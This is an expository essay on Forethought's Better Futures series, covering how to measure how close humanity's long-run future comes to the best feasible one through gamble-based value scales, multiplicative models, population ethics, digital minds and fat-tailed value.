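# How hard it is to reach a good long-run future: moral convergence, bargaining and compromise

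## What is being estimated, and on what scale

Most research on humanity's long-run future has been about whether there will be one. Philosophers and forecasters have estimated the chance that engineered pathogens or misaligned AI will end human civilisation, and have looked for ways to lower it. A second question is how close the future will come to the best one people could have made, if humanity gets through this century without destroying itself or permanently losing its prospects.

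A rich, free and peaceful future might come very close to the best possible one if most such futures are about equally good, or fall far short if the best futures are far better than the rest and nobody steers towards them. The answer depends partly on ethics (what makes a future good) and partly on what people will want and what they will manage to get from each other. The fullest treatment so far is *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote two of the essays with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. The series refers to "the correct moral view" as though there were one. MacAskill allows readers who doubt that there are objective moral facts to substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection, which changes little in the argument.

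### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill splits the value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of a best feasible future. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

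Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, derives the product of the two in a few lines. Either humanity survives the century or it does not, so

expected value = P(survival) × (value given survival) + P(no survival) × (value given no survival).

If failure to survive is worth zero, the second term vanishes, leaving Surviving × Flourishing. A civilisation that gets through this century could still perish in a later one. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing anyone does now changes this risk. The risk then scales the value of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

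Exactly zero would be too strict a test of failure, since on many moral views a world under misaligned AI would have at least some value, positive or negative. The *Supplement* therefore counts a future as near zero if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Treating these futures as worth exactly zero makes little difference with the figures MacAskill uses to illustrate the model, 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. Their product is 0.08, and the neglected term is at most 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002. With Flourishing at 0.1%, the same term could be a quarter of the product, so the approximation is accurate only when Flourishing is well outside the near-zero band.

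Surviving, in this sense, differs from avoiding extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the case of an AI that takes over, makes a future of almost no value, and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as people keep giant pandas. Humanity avoids extinction in that world but still fails to survive in the relevant sense. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering count against Flourishing instead, because their value is far below zero rather than near it. MacAskill and Trammell concede that the division is awkward, because some AI takeovers count as failures to survive and others as failures to flourish, but say that they found no better one.

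The model also assumes that Flourishing is positive. If it were negative, a higher chance of Surviving would lower the expected value of the future. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), the post that announced the series, a reader wrote that survival is good only if the future it makes possible is good, and MacAskill agreed.

### Building the scale from gambles

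Measuring a "share of the value" requires a unit, and there is no obvious unit for adding up happiness, freedom and knowledge. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) derive one from gambles, with a method that decision theorists have long used to measure what a person wants. They apply it to how good outcomes are according to a moral view, which need not match what anyone wants.

The scale has two points fixed by stipulation. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to nothing and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has the value 0. A best feasible future has the value 1 and is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only about one possible future in ten thousand turns out better. Values slightly or even far above 1 are therefore possible.

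The percentile has to come from somebody's probability distribution, and the choice of whose matters. If it were the reader's own distribution at the time of reading, she could never find out that she had been wrong about how good the best feasible future is. If the benchmark rose whenever the world's prospects improved, those improvements would bring the world no closer to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the distribution of an observer who knows far more than anyone does today but still cannot predict how chaotic processes will turn out, and they then keep the benchmark fixed.

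We value every other future by comparing it with a gamble. Suppose a future F is better than extinction but worse than the benchmark. We compare a guarantee of F with a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The guarantee is better at p = 0, and the gamble is better at p = 1. The value of F is the p in between at which the two are equally good.

The most useful test compares a guarantee of F with a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. F is worth less than 0.5 if the gamble is better, and more than 0.5 if the guarantee is better.

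The value of a future worse than extinction depends on which gamble between it and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. If the gamble has even odds, the bad future has a value of −1. If it has a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of the bad one, the value is −9. On some moral views, the worst futures are thousands of times further below zero than the best are above it.

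Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" if it has more than half the value of a best feasible future, and "near-best", or a "eutopia", if it has more than 90%. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 on this scale is worth exactly as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55.

All of this concerns which prospect is better, and so which one to hope for, but it does not imply that anyone should choose the gamble. A person can think a 50–50 shot at a best feasible future is the better prospect and also think it would be monstrous to take that risk on behalf of everyone alive.

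### Which moral views the scale leaves out

The procedure works only for moral views whose rankings satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected-utility theory.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Without this there might be no p to find.
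- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third thing is better than a coin toss between B and that same third thing.

If all four conditions hold, numbers can reproduce the view's whole ranking of prospects. Choosing two of those numbers determines the rest, much as choosing values for the freezing and boiling points of water determines the Celsius scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill name two kinds of view that fall outside the framework. On some views, certain outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Other views have no place for the impartial goodness of outcomes at all. The remaining axioms exclude further views. The view that no benefit could make up for even the smallest chance of some particular evil violates continuity, and the view that risk is bad in itself, apart from the outcomes it may lead to, typically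 violates independence. Non-consequentialists, who think the rightness of an act depends on more than its results, still fit the framework if they can rank the results.

Completeness is the hardest assumption to accept, and MacAskill calls it "a very substantive assumption". A thoughtful person might decline to say how a small civilisation of great artists compares with a vast one of contented people, even after hearing every argument. If many comparisons between futures are like that, there is no single figure for the share of achievable value that a future reaches, and at best there is a range.

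Because gambles define the numbers, the scale also doesn't separate caution from how good a future is. Suppose that on some moral view a guarantee of a good, modest future is better than a 70% chance of a best feasible one. The modest future then scores above 0.7, whatever the reason for the ranking. The reason may be that the modest future contains most of what matters, or that the view is risk-averse. Two people who picture the same futures and admire the same things in them can therefore give very different scores solely because one is more cautious.

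### The fraction of great futures and the average future

The probability that the future is mostly great is different from the average value of possible futures. Flourishing is the average. Here are five ways a hundred equally likely futures might turn out.

| A hundred equally likely futures | Fraction mostly great | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 worth 1, 90 worth 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 worth 1, 90 worth 0.4 | 10% | 0.46 |
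| All 100 worth 0.4 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 60 worth 0.55, 40 worth 0 | 60% | 0.33 |
| 99 worth 1, 1 worth −100 | 99% | −0.01 |

The third row has no mostly-great futures, yet its average value is higher than that of the fourth, where most futures pass the threshold. In the last row, one terrible future in a hundred cancels out ninety-nine of the best. Even if every future has a value between 0 and 1, knowing that 10% are mostly great only narrows the average to between 0.05 and 0.55.

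A less artificial case is Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, in which the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is 1/32, or about 0.03, and the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64. Setting this percentile as the value of a best feasible future makes the average future worth about 5% of a best feasible one, which is about eight times the share of futures that are mostly great (about 0.6%).

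They would nearly coincide if futures were all either almost worthless or almost perfect, as in the first row of the table. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that likely scenarios may fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls a strong form of this idea Dichotomy and rejects it, mainly because groups with different values may divide the future's resources between them. If one group uses its share very well and the others waste theirs, the total value could be anywhere on the scale, depending on the size of that share. One commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* agrees that the strong form is implausible but defends a weaker one, on which most lasting changes that move the world away from the best outcomes leave it less than 10% as good. In that case, few futures fall in the middle of the scale, and the fraction is a fair guide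 to the average.

The essays use both quantities but attach different conditions to them. When Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how large the target is, they ask for a fraction, and they assume that nobody tries more seriously than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. Flourishing has no such restriction, so it takes into account whatever people will do on purpose. The fraction could therefore be tiny and Flourishing still be high, if enough people later aim at the target and hit it.

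### Common-sense utopia

Abstract numbers are easier to judge against a concrete future, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use one called common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, and they can live on Earth or beyond it. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they have many different groups and cultures to join. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and there is very little suffering among animals or non-biological beings. The civilisation stays largely within our solar system.

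Most people would call common-sense utopia a triumph. It is at least mostly great on the view that Moorhouse and MacAskill label easygoing liberalism, which requires little beyond material abundance and the freedom to live as one likes. Its score can be very different on other views. In an illustration with three versions of utilitarianism, they give it 0.8 on the two versions where total value has a ceiling and 0.0001 on the version where it has none. A score of 0.8 means that a gamble between a best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia only if the chance of the best feasible future is above 80%. With a score of 0.0001, the gamble is better at any chance above one in ten thousand.

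The second figure is counterintuitive. Forethought describes the common-sense reaction as the view that no future could be so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. That reaction is strong, but refusing the gamble shows only that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.001. To call it mostly great, one must also refuse the 50–50 gamble, and intuitions about that are less unanimous. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it far from obvious that so many wonderful-looking futures fall below 0.5, and they reach that conclusion by argument, despite how good the examples seem.

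### Small fractions of something enormous

A future that scores 0.00001 on this scale can still contain a great deal of good, because the score measures only how far it is from the best future. Moorhouse made this point in April 2026, while answering readers' questions about the essays. He worried that the way he and MacAskill had framed the subject could make good futures sound barren, and called this a potential "missing mood". Our own world with all its pain removed, he said, might score just as low. The joy, freedom and discovery in a near-zero future would be real, and could dwarf everything good that has happened so far.

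MacAskill makes a similar point with Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth, where food is unlimited and nobody grows old. A medieval peasant might well think that people in rich countries live there now, but those people do not think so and can list what is wrong. Likewise, a future that looks like utopia to us could achieve only a small part of what is possible.

The reply does correct the tone, since nobody should read "1% of the achievable value" as "bleak". But the comparative claim is as harsh as before, because the scale consists only of comparisons with gambles. Anyone who scores a joyful world at 0.00001 must accept that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be a hundred times better. A reader who finds that absurd disagrees with the score, and therefore with the moral view that produced it, and kinder wording won't resolve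 that disagreement.

### The questions in order

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the problem to an expedition sailing to an uninhabited island. The ship is more likely to get there if the island is large and close, or if the navigation is good. It also helps if the ship can send out small boats, and if the voyage can succeed without everyone aboard landing.

The first question is what fraction of the futures that might arise without deliberate steering are mostly great. If most are, Flourishing is high and the remaining questions matter much less. If few are, people have to aim for a mostly great future, and the next question is whether their moral views will converge on the right target and whether they will care enough to act on them. If only a minority do, the estimate depends on how much of the world's resources that minority controls. The minority may be able to trade with everyone else,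 giving up things it values little for things it values a great deal, and the gains could be large. The estimate also depends on what can go wrong, including threats between bargaining parties and a seizure of power that prevents bargaining.

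## Counting the mistakes that could cost most of the value

When nobody steers towards the best futures, the share of futures that turn out mostly great depends on how many things can go wrong and how much value each mistake removes. If a typical mistake removes 5% of the future's value, a civilisation can make a dozen and still keep more than half. But it has to get nearly everything right if a single mistake can remove nine-tenths.

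### Costly mistakes and likely ones

In his 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known case that a single mistake could lose most of the future's value. He imagines a powerful mind that has almost all human values but lacks one. Without boredom, the mind might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. If it wanted our favourite feelings but didn't care whether they were about anything real, it would enjoy the thrill of discovery without discovering anything. In his last example, the mind makes real discoveries but nobody conscious is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He thinks these futures are almost worthless, although each keeps most of what people care about. He claims that more than one omission would have this effect, but not that every omission would.

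The examples depend on a mind that reshapes everything to suit its goals, so whatever it doesn't value disappears. *On the fragility of values*, a LessWrong post, argues that values are fragile while somebody is defining them and fairly robust afterwards. On a modest assumption about units, a mind that maximised human values plus some unrelated goal would still run a good world. A commenter added that the modern world produces huge amounts of carbon dioxide without anyone maximising it, so a good that nobody maximises might be plentiful too. Human societies pursue many goals at once and none of them to the limit, so Yudkowsky's argument is little evidence of how often they would lose something essential.

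In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) gives two reasons to think that societies often make grave errors. The first is that nearly every past society approved of something horrific while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. We have much the same grounds for confidence as they had. Williams expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

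His other reason is that small chances of error add up. Suppose we are 95% sure that each of fifteen practices, such as our prisons and our response to world poverty, is not a moral catastrophe. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so at least one catastrophe is more likely than not. Williams calls these figures conservative, partly because many possible errors exclude each other. We may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both. If all fifteen errors excluded each other, the chance of making one would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. If they could only occur together, the chance of any error would be just 5%.

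A society can also err on either side of a moral question. If human fetuses have a full right to life, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year for decades. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig has even a hundredth of ours, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor animals count, a million women a year disrupt their lives to continue accidental pregnancies because their culture wrongly taught them that they should.

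But Williams counts wrongs comparable to seriously victimising a million people a year, about one in eight thousand people alive. A world could contain such a wrong and lose only a small share of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill use his phrase "moral catastrophe" differently, to mean a large loss of value, whoever is to blame. They argue that adherents of most moral outlooks should think one is happening today. For opponents of abortion it is more than 70 million abortions a year, for environmentalists the destruction of ecosystems, and for many socialists extreme inequality. They claim only that a significant fraction of the value is missing on each outlook, which is weaker than claiming that most of it is.

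Moorhouse and MacAskill's strongest example of a larger loss is animal farming. Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery, and they think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If they are right, one error has cancelled most or all of the value of centuries of progress, even as the world grew richer and freer. The example will not convince readers who give animals little moral weight.

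### Four errors that wealth would not correct

Because the world's present flaws might disappear once everyone was rich, Moorhouse and MacAskill look for errors that could persist even if everyone had most of what they wanted for themselves.

One mistake that could lose most of the future's value is getting population size wrong. Every theory in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, has serious drawbacks. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username), a forum summary of the essay, points to "impossibility theorems", proofs that no theory can satisfy all of several principles that each seem obvious. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On critical-level views, only wellbeing above some positive level adds value, and any shortfall below that level subtracts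 from it. Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing. In the simplest version, which MacAskill credits to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, value is average wellbeing times a function of population size that gradually levels off.

Suppose the same resources could support any of three populations. Let the critical level be 5 units of wellbeing per life, and let Ng's function be flat from ten billion people upwards. For each view, the table shows the value of each population as a share of the value of the best of the three.

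| Population | Total view | Critical-level view | Variable-value view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion lives at 100 units | 0.005 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 trillion lives at 20 units | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 trillion lives at 2 units | 1 | −20 | 0.02 |

Every population scores below half on two of the three views, and the largest is far worse than extinction on one view. The inhabitants might never notice a mistake, because adding people to a society needn't make the existing ones better off. The length of lives also matters. A civilisation might run digital minds for a single task and then shut them down. A life that short may contain too little wellbeing to reach the critical level, however pleasant it is, so on a critical-level view a world of such lives could be worse than an empty one.

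A separate question is what standing to give digital minds, which may one day far outnumber biological ones. If people own them, as people own software now, their lives may go much worse than they could have, even without suffering. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its work. If death is bad in itself, shutting such beings down would be an enormous loss. Giving them full rights, including the vote, would avoid these wrongs, but a digital population that starts at one million and doubles every year would outnumber ten billion humans within fourteen years and could then outvote them on everything. On views that give special importance to human values, that might mean losing almost all the future's value.

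Compromises also have drawbacks. A society could protect digital minds from mistreatment and keep the vote for humans, but it would rule most of its members without their consent. It could refuse to create digital minds at all, but that might forgo most of the lives the future could have contained, which is a loss on the total view. If digital minds turn out not to be conscious, a society that devotes most of its resources to them will have built Yudkowsky's universe with nobody there to enjoy it.

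Choosing the wrong theory of wellbeing could be more dangerous than it seems today, when the theories agree about most things. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. On objective-list theories, knowledge, friendship and beauty matter too, while preference-satisfactionists think a life goes well when people get what they want. Money, health and education help on any of these theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain this agreement by noting that successful theories all have to fit our intuitions about the same familiar cases. Theories that fit those cases can still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones.

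A civilisation that can design minds would be well beyond those points. It might fill the world with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. On an objective-list theory, that could lose almost all the value. Preference-satisfactionists would have to worry about designers making beings who want only what they already have. Whether a world of happy, learned and affectionate people is a safe compromise depends on how many resources it needs. If the same amount of happiness could be produced as pure bliss with a thousandth of the resources, and twice as much bliss is twice as good, then for a hedonist this world has only 0.1% of the achievable value.

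Moorhouse and MacAskill's remaining case is the ownership of space. They think people will probably settle other star systems if humanity survives, perhaps within decades if AI speeds up industry enough. The first settlers may take essentially all the resources that anyone will ever have. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, a few people who are especially able and willing to grab them could end up with nearly everything. Giving everyone alive an equal share would prevent that, but if trade is difficult, much would go to people who have no use for it, waste it or do harm with it. Some environmentalists, and some people concerned chiefly with suffering, would rather leave most of the cosmos alone. Anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would see that as losing most of the possible value. Later generations may be unable to undo a bad allocation, because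 the owner of a star system may be able to defend it indefinitely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list nine more possible mistakes and expect they have missed some. A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might also fill the world with copies of one ideal life when variety is what matters. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse described people with "humanity forever" views, who might see a future without recognisably human values as empty even if nothing in it is cruel. Others think a great future has to be radically unlike us.

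Discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits because they come later, shows how much value a small error can destroy. Suppose someone in 2100 can gain one unit of value next year by giving up half a unit in every year from 2250 until the world ends a million years later. If she discounts the future at 3% a year, the losses add up to less than a quarter of a unit, so she accepts. Without discounting, they add up to nearly half a million units. Moorhouse and MacAskill give this example with a rate of 2%, but that is slightly too low, because the discounted losses then exceed the gain.

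At most one answer to each question is correct, but people may still find it. Whether reflection would lead them to it is a separate matter. The disagreements do mean that no option is good enough on every reasonable view, so people can't play safe by choosing one. A society that picked at random among three options on each of four issues would have a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four right.

### Value as a product

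Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, to explain how one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. Their example has six factors, scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average score is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. If the 0.03 rose to 0.9, the product would be 0.64.

The toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, put the average future at about 5% of a best feasible one. Its average product of 1/32 is simply (1/2)⁵, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. To find the benchmark we need the whole distribution. If V is the product, then

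P(V ≤ v) = v × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln(1/v).

This probability reaches 0.9999 at v = 0.641. A mostly-great future therefore needs a product above 0.32, which has a probability of about 0.6% under the formula. The median future achieves about 1.5% of the best feasible value, even less than the average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the model using the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the benchmark instead of the 99.99th. With that lower benchmark, the average is still only about 6.5% and the mostly-great fraction about 1.6%.

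The other assumptions matter much more. The next table changes them and rescales each version to its own 99.99th percentile.

| Model | Average future | Fraction mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors from 0 to 1, multiplied | 5% | 0.6% |
| The same, but all five always have equal scores | 17% | 13% |
| Five independent factors from 0 to 1, averaged | 55% | 62% |
| Five independent factors from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 64% | 95% |
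| Thirteen independent factors from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 46% | 30% |

Anyone who wants to use the model has to decide which row is closest to the truth, and the evidence is thin.

### Which assumptions real cases support

Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the distribution of wealth to support the view that the factors in a world's value multiply. Wealth is roughly lognormally distributed, as we would expect if many separate advantages multiplied, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But evidence about what causes wealth doesn't show how happiness and autonomy combine to make a world good.

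Their comparison with a single life is more relevant. Someone with good health, work and friends but severe depression may have a level of wellbeing much nearer to the median than to the best lives. Simple averaging can't explain this, since one complete failure among five factors would lower wellbeing by at most a fifth of the maximum. Strict multiplication overstates the loss, because few people would say that a depressed person with a loving family has a life worth almost nothing. The goods in a human life seem to reinforce each other without any one being indispensable, so the truth is somewhere between the first and third rows. But some moral views do involve literal multiplication. Under total utilitarianism, the value of a population is its size times its average wellbeing, so if either is close to zero, the other has to be enormous to make up for it.

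Independence is the weakest assumption. Past societies tended to combine slavery, cruel punishments and the subjection of women, which suggests that these wrongs had common causes. The items on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list also affect each other. Whoever owns the stars will have a large say over how many people live there and what rights digital minds have. A society that reflects poorly on moral questions will probably get several of them wrong. In the comments on the forum summary, Moorhouse noted that correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor on average. The second row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the expected value more than triples.

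Factors may also compete, as bliss and autonomy would if they needed the same resources. Competition lowers the best feasible value, which makes that value easier to approach. If two factors trade off so that they always sum to 1, their product can't exceed 0.25 and averages about 0.17, so the average future has two-thirds of the best feasible value. With two independent factors, it would have only a quarter.

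The even spread of scores between 0 and 1 is a convenient assumption with no data behind it. Wealth and good medicine should push scores for factors like health towards 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill deliberately left such factors off their list, and an even spread may be too optimistic for those that remain. Most of the scores in the population table are 0.2 or less. Even when every factor scores high, adding more factors makes a mostly great future less likely. If five factors each score between 0.8 and 1, almost every future is mostly great, but with thirteen, the number Moorhouse and MacAskill list, fewer than a third are.

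The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the comments. If value is the product of many fragile factors, fixing some of them will still leave plenty of others wrong, and the future will still be a near-total failure. He concluded that the most valuable futures are those in which value is not fragile, for instance because better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. For example, someone might give 80% credence to the first row of the table and 20% to the fourth. Before any rescaling, the averages for those rows are 0.03 and 0.59, so more than four-fifths of her expected value comes from the model she thinks unlikely.

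MacAskill replied that how strong this argument is depends on the number of factors. With a hundred factors, the average product is below 10⁻³⁰ and Shulman is right. But with five, a society that gets four of them perfectly right has an average value of 0.5, or 78% of the original benchmark, and the last factor is well worth fixing. MacAskill accepted the argument for futures in which people find the right values and act on them. He rejected it where the target is large only because some moral view is easily satisfied. In that case, he argued, we would have to compare how much is at stake on different moral views, and it would be a mistake to treat their best futures as equally valuable.

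### Whether abundance and freedom are enough

Many people will object to this list of errors because they think that if everyone is rich, safe and free to live as they like, it hardly matters whether they choose bliss or scholarship, or whether there are ten billion of them or a trillion. On this easygoing liberal view, a common-sense utopia is mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that this view is attractive because people tend to think life would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then raise their standards once they get it. Inhabitants of common-sense utopia might likewise see how much better things could be. This tendency is weak evidence about value, though, because someone who grows dissatisfied with a wonderful life may have discovered a real shortcoming or may just have got used to that life. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that people could engineer their preferences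 to be content with mediocre circumstances. Neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction would then be much evidence of how good their lives are.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* defended a version of the liberal answer, suggesting that humans want, roughly, for all sentient beings to get to do what they want. The best future might then be a universe full of computers simulating minds, each in its own fantasy world. The commenter also doubted that the details matter yet, because the practical task is the same whatever the answer is. That task is to make AI safe, put well-intentioned people in charge of it, and leave the philosophy for later. MacAskill replied that he thinks the questions matter now, though he called the work exploratory and said it was unclear how much progress anyone could make.

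The commenter's proposal already assumes answers to much of the list. It gives digital minds full standing, fills the universe with them, and treats getting what one wants as enough for a good life. Someone who wanted a small human civilisation on a restored Earth could also call herself an easygoing liberal, and she would think that universe had gone badly wrong.

Liberals can still reasonably say their list is shorter. If they don't care how many people there are or what those people do with their freedom, most of the thirteen items drop out. They still have to decide which beings are entitled to freedom, and whether a wish counts if a manufacturer built it in. If those two questions are the only uncertain factors, and they are independent and uniform as before, then under the product model the average future has 25% of the best feasible value, and about 16% of futures are mostly great.

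## Choosing how value grows with resources

The easygoing liberal cares little about numbers, and whether that is right depends on how a civilisation's value grows with the resources it uses well. If twice the resources always give twice the value, a civilisation that stays in one solar system misses almost all the value it could have achieved, however well its members live. But it may achieve nearly all of that value if value levels off early.

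On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. On a bounded view, total value cannot exceed some ceiling, so extra resources eventually add very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside two other possibilities. If value grew faster than resources, it would be worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner, which they find very implausible. A view on which value grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling would have most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

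### One galaxy among twenty billion

On a linear view, the value of the universe is the sum of the values of large parcels of space and time, where each parcel's value does not depend on what the others contain. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Civilisations may gain from specialisation and trade as they grow, but Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these gains even out at the largest scales.

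They count 20 billion galaxies in the "affectable universe", the part that a civilisation from Earth could still influence. An ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, provided nobody else would put the other galaxies to very good use. They estimate that 10²² stars are reachable. If every star could support an equally good society, common-sense utopia, which takes up about one star system, would score 10⁻²². The 0.0001 they gave it in their illustration was a stand-in for some tiny number, and is far higher than this estimate.

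A civilisation's score is the share of available resources it uses multiplied by how well it uses them, so settling the galaxies isn't enough on its own. A civilisation that used 70% of the reachable galaxies 70% as well as possible would score 0.49 out of 1.

### How much better the best uses are

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of a galaxy are far better than almost all others. In their terms, value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to account for much of the total. If most uses were about equally good, a mostly great future would require little more than expansion on a linear view. Since that view adds up the value of each parcel of resources independently, some arrangement of matter and energy must give the most value per unit, and the best possible future would contain as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might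 be a planet whose civilisation lasts for ages, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If few of the likely uses are even half as good as this arrangement, only a small share of likely futures would be mostly great.

This holds even if the differences aren't enormous. Suppose each future devotes all its resources to one kind of use, and value per unit of resources is lognormally distributed across futures, with the benchmark at the 99.99th percentile as before.

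| Value at the 84th percentile, compared with the median | Value at the benchmark, compared with the median | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 40% |
| 1.6 times | 6.4 times | 1% |
| 2.7 times | 41 times | 0.1% |

If the best use of resources is about six times as good as the typical use, that is enough to make the target small. The evidence only has to support a gap of that size, but the gap must be in the right quantity.

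Much of Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence comes from fat-tailed distributions of things other than value, such as wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works and scientific citations. But big cities attract people because they are big, and famous papers attract citations because they are famous, and it isn't obvious that anything similar affects how good a life is. Global health is more relevant, since some programmes produce far more health per dollar than others. Even there, donors who study the evidence can pick the best programmes, so the spread among all programmes is wider than the spread among those that well-informed people would fund.

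As their first evidence about experience, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. They suspect both men were exaggerating. They also point out that the two men had very similar brains, and that nobody knows what other kinds of mind could feel.

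They also cite a survey from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), which set out to test whether the strongest human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recruited people in 2019 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and kept 97 of 110 responses after removing those that looked automated or careless. Respondents recalled their two most intense pleasures and wrote how many times more intense the top one was, then did the same for pains. The median answer was two in both cases. If every further step down also halved the intensity, an experience six or seven steps below the strongest would be about a hundredth as intense.

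However, nobody measured those lower steps, and the numbers are hard to interpret. Respondents also rated each experience from 0 to 10, and more than 85% gave a ratio larger than their own ratings implied. For instance, someone might rate two experiences 10 and 8 but call the first twice as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people rate their strongest experiences too close together because the scale stops at 10. Respondents may also have said "twice as intense" when they only meant "clearly more intense".

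The researchers then simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences each. Ratios from a lognormal distribution of experiences matched the survey better than ratios from a bell curve. But the researchers had rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the test compared only the shape of the spread, not its size. A few respondents who exaggerated could produce much the same shape. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy list exaggeration, poor numeracy and faulty memory among their concerns, and describe the survey as a pilot for a larger one.

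Even if a perfect survey of this kind found fat tails in the intensity of people's experiences, that would be only weak evidence about lives that a civilisation had planned. A human brain uses about the same resources in bliss as in boredom, so large differences in intensity would suggest large differences in value per unit of resources, at least for a hedonist. But the people surveyed mostly came upon their best experiences by luck. A civilisation that could design experiences might make the best ones routine, and its typical use of resources would then be close to the best.

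Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that uncertainty supports their case, because anyone who suspects a fat tail should expect one on average. Suppose someone thinks the best use is equally likely to be 1.5 times or 1,000 times as good as the typical one. If she holds the value of the typical use fixed, the best use is on average about 500 times as good, and a typical future achieves 0.2% of that. But she also thinks there is a 50% chance that a typical future is two-thirds as good as the best, so its expected share of the best future's value is about 33%. The reply shows that most of the value at stake lies in the cases where the tail is fat, but not that mostly great futures are rare.

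### Small chances of enormous prizes

The usual objection to linear views is that they are fanatical, meaning they rank a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome above a guarantee of an excellent one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If common-sense utopia is worth 10⁻²² as much as a near-best future, the gamble's expected value is about 10¹⁷ times higher.

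The objection doesn't depend on such small probabilities, about which many people distrust their intuitions. On a linear view, a 20% chance of ten common-sense utopias and an 80% chance of extinction is twice as good as one common-sense utopia for certain.

As with the 50–50 gamble, a defender can accept the ranking and still refuse to take the risk. MacAskill makes this point in a footnote to the collected edition of the essays, but admits that the ranking seems wrong even if no one acts on it.

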